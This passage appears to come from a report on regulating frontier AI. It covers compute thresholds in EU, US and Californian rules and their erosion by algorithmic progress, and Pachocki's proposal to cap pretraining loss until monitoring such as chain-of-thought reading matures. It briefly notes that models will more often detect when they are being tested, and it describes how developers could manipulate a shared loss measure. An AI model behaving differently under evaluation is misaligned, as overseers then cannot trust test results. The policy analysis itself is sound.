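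Anthropic's position shows how hard it is for one company to slow down alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down. But according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is consistent with the table, in which a company that slows down alone keeps only a tenth of the market.

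In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety. He calls this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

A government that wants special rules for the most capable models needs a way to identify them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why training compute was an attractive measure. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can find out who is preparing one. Scaling laws give them a rough idea of what the run will produce. A high compute threshold also places the burden on a few wealthy companies and spares small developers and users.

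Regulators can apply this test before training begins, because the developer knows how many parameters and tokens it plans to use. By the rule C = 6ND, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3, reaches a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 110 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below that threshold, and the largest exceeded it at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

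| Rule | Threshold for training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Took effect in January 2026 |

Under the European Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk on other grounds, and must keep the criteria up to date. The American order had a second threshold for data centres, based on their maximum computing speed. Both American figures were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce chose better ones.

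### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Better training methods weaken the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms make compute about 3.0 times as productive and the physical compute used for training grows 3.6-fold. The table shows how a regulator would have to change a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for two different purposes if both rates continued.

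| Years after the start | To keep covering equally capable models | To keep covering only the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

A fixed compute threshold does not work for long, whether a regulator is worried about a particular level of ability or wants to supervise only the leading companies. The first aim requires lowering the threshold every year and supervising more and more developers, while the second requires raising it.

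Magic's V5 model is an extreme example. Training it took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. If Magic's own estimate of its efficiency gains is right, matching V5 with the company's early-2026 methods would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every training-compute threshold in the table of rules.

A regulator who counted only pretraining compute would miss the training done afterwards. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reportedly started from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, so all three would have had the same count. The European Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording can cover reasoning models without considerable stretching. That seems too pessimistic about training, since a recital of the Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total. California's law includes reinforcement learning. But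 neither total includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, so a company can let its model reason for a hundred times as long without bringing it closer to the threshold.

In January 2025, soon after press reports of disappointing training runs, Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's loss has since fallen steeply, so that part of his argument now looks weak. His wider warning still applies, because it requires only that models can also improve in ways that a count of training compute does not capture.

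Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as only a first filter. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, and officials can still examine a dangerous model below it. Caputo expects the European threshold to matter more than this defence implies, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and would struggle to decide which models to examine without a clear number. He recommends that regulators require more transparency and monitor data, the compute used to answer questions, and new algorithms. The defence is sound as long as someone keeps revising the threshold, because developers can build more capable models below a fixed threshold each year.

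### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki's November 2026 essay for OpenAI proposes a limit that would take better algorithms into account. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would then agree on further limits. The limits would also depend on other measurements, which he does not specify. PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

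He also wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such a model, on how to test it and how critics should try to break the argument that it is safe. He expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable as loss falls, partly because models will more often detect a test.

An advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that a model still counts as equally advanced if a better method lets a company reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment quoted in thezvi, called loss a much better basis than compute for this reason.

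The disadvantage of a limit on loss is that nobody knows the loss before training, so regulators would have to rely on forecasts. At a limit of 0.70, a forecast as accurate as Marin's would be off by about 0.001. That would be precise enough, but only if the company had a well-tested training recipe and reported its small runs honestly.

Pachocki himself names four difficulties: developers' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, it does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

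The unknown floor makes it hard to tell when a limit would take effect. Suppose developers agreed on a loss limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's test code, and the best model's loss was 0.76. The estimates below use the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit and Epoch AI's growth rate of 10.7-fold a year for effective compute.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time at that growth rate |
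|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 times | about 7 months |
| 0.65 | 84 times | about 22 months |

The same number could therefore halt development almost at once or leave nearly two more years of growth.

### Support and criticism

Among other developers, Microsoft supported the proposal most clearly. Mustafa Suleyman wrote that the company fully supported OpenAI's transparency initiative and would share its pretraining progress on a common test set. He called the publication a step towards coordination on pacing but did not commit Microsoft to any limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called loss a natural quantity to track and limit.

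Other developers have been more reserved. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Anthropic had published no comparable figures. According to thezvi, the company's share sale meant that securities law restricted what it could release until 14 December. Hindustan Times asks whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a shared limit.

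Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give the most detailed analysis. They considered a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development.

They worry that companies could manipulate the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it, so its average loss would be infinite, however capable it was. That trick would be obvious, but a subtler one might not be. For example, a company could train a model to give a probability of one in a million, instead of 50%, to tokens that make up 1% of the test text. The loss would rise by 0.01 × (13.8 − 0.7), or 0.13, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.83.

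Larsen and colleagues suggest that skilled auditors could read the training code and data, then briefly train the model further to bring out any hidden ability. Auditors would still face unclear cases, such as when a company has changed its tokenizer or trained its models to predict several tokens at once.

A limit would also let unused progress accumulate, because companies could keep improving their training methods while it held. If methods improved threefold a year, a company that had waited two years could train a model with nine times the effective compute on the same hardware as soon as the limit ended. Someone could also steal or leak the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They note that almost every way of slowing AI has a similar drawback, and that this drawback outweighs the time gained only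 if the later burst of progress does enough harm.

They still worry that companies could keep advancing through later training alone, but they consider this a reason to add other limits rather than to reject this one. They also point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether companies comply.

Creating a shared test set may be harder for a third party than Larsen and colleagues think. Every company would be tested on the same text, but Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can change which of two groups of models appears better. If that text were code, a company that had trained on little code would look less advanced than it was, and could go further before it reached the limit.

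### Acting early and waiting

In the debate over when to regulate, both sides appeal to the predictability of loss. Those who favour early action can point out that legislation is slow. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows more than a hundredfold in two years, so a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models trained with far more effective compute than the ones legislators discussed. Caputo notes that scaling laws give governments a chance to prepare for such advances.

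Pachocki's argument depends just as much on his inability to predict which abilities the next fall in loss will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted in thezvi, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers need safeguards before they train the model.

The argument for waiting also relies on the smooth curve. If loss falls gradually, regulators may have time to respond once tests reveal a real danger, and can then write a rule that fits the technology. Rules written early risk covering the wrong thing. Caputo observes that the European Act covers "models", although systems and agents built from models may become a more important source of risk. Ord's argument about poor returns also gives some support for waiting, because rising costs might slow progress without any law. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic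 prefers a limit based on tests of ability, which would also postpone the decision until a model exists to be tested.

The case for waiting is weakest where it relies on loss to predict ability, because some test scores in Du and colleagues' experiments began to rise without warning. According to The New Republic, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover some abilities only after releasing a model. The same gap in knowledge weakens the case for acting early. Nobody can show that a particular loss marks the start of danger, so a limit might be very burdensome and prevent no harm.

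The choice therefore depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily a government could correct it. Requiring developers to report large planned runs and their predicted loss imposes little burden, and a government can drop the requirement if it proves useless. A limit on loss imposes a heavy burden and becomes harder to remove safely as unused methods accumulate.
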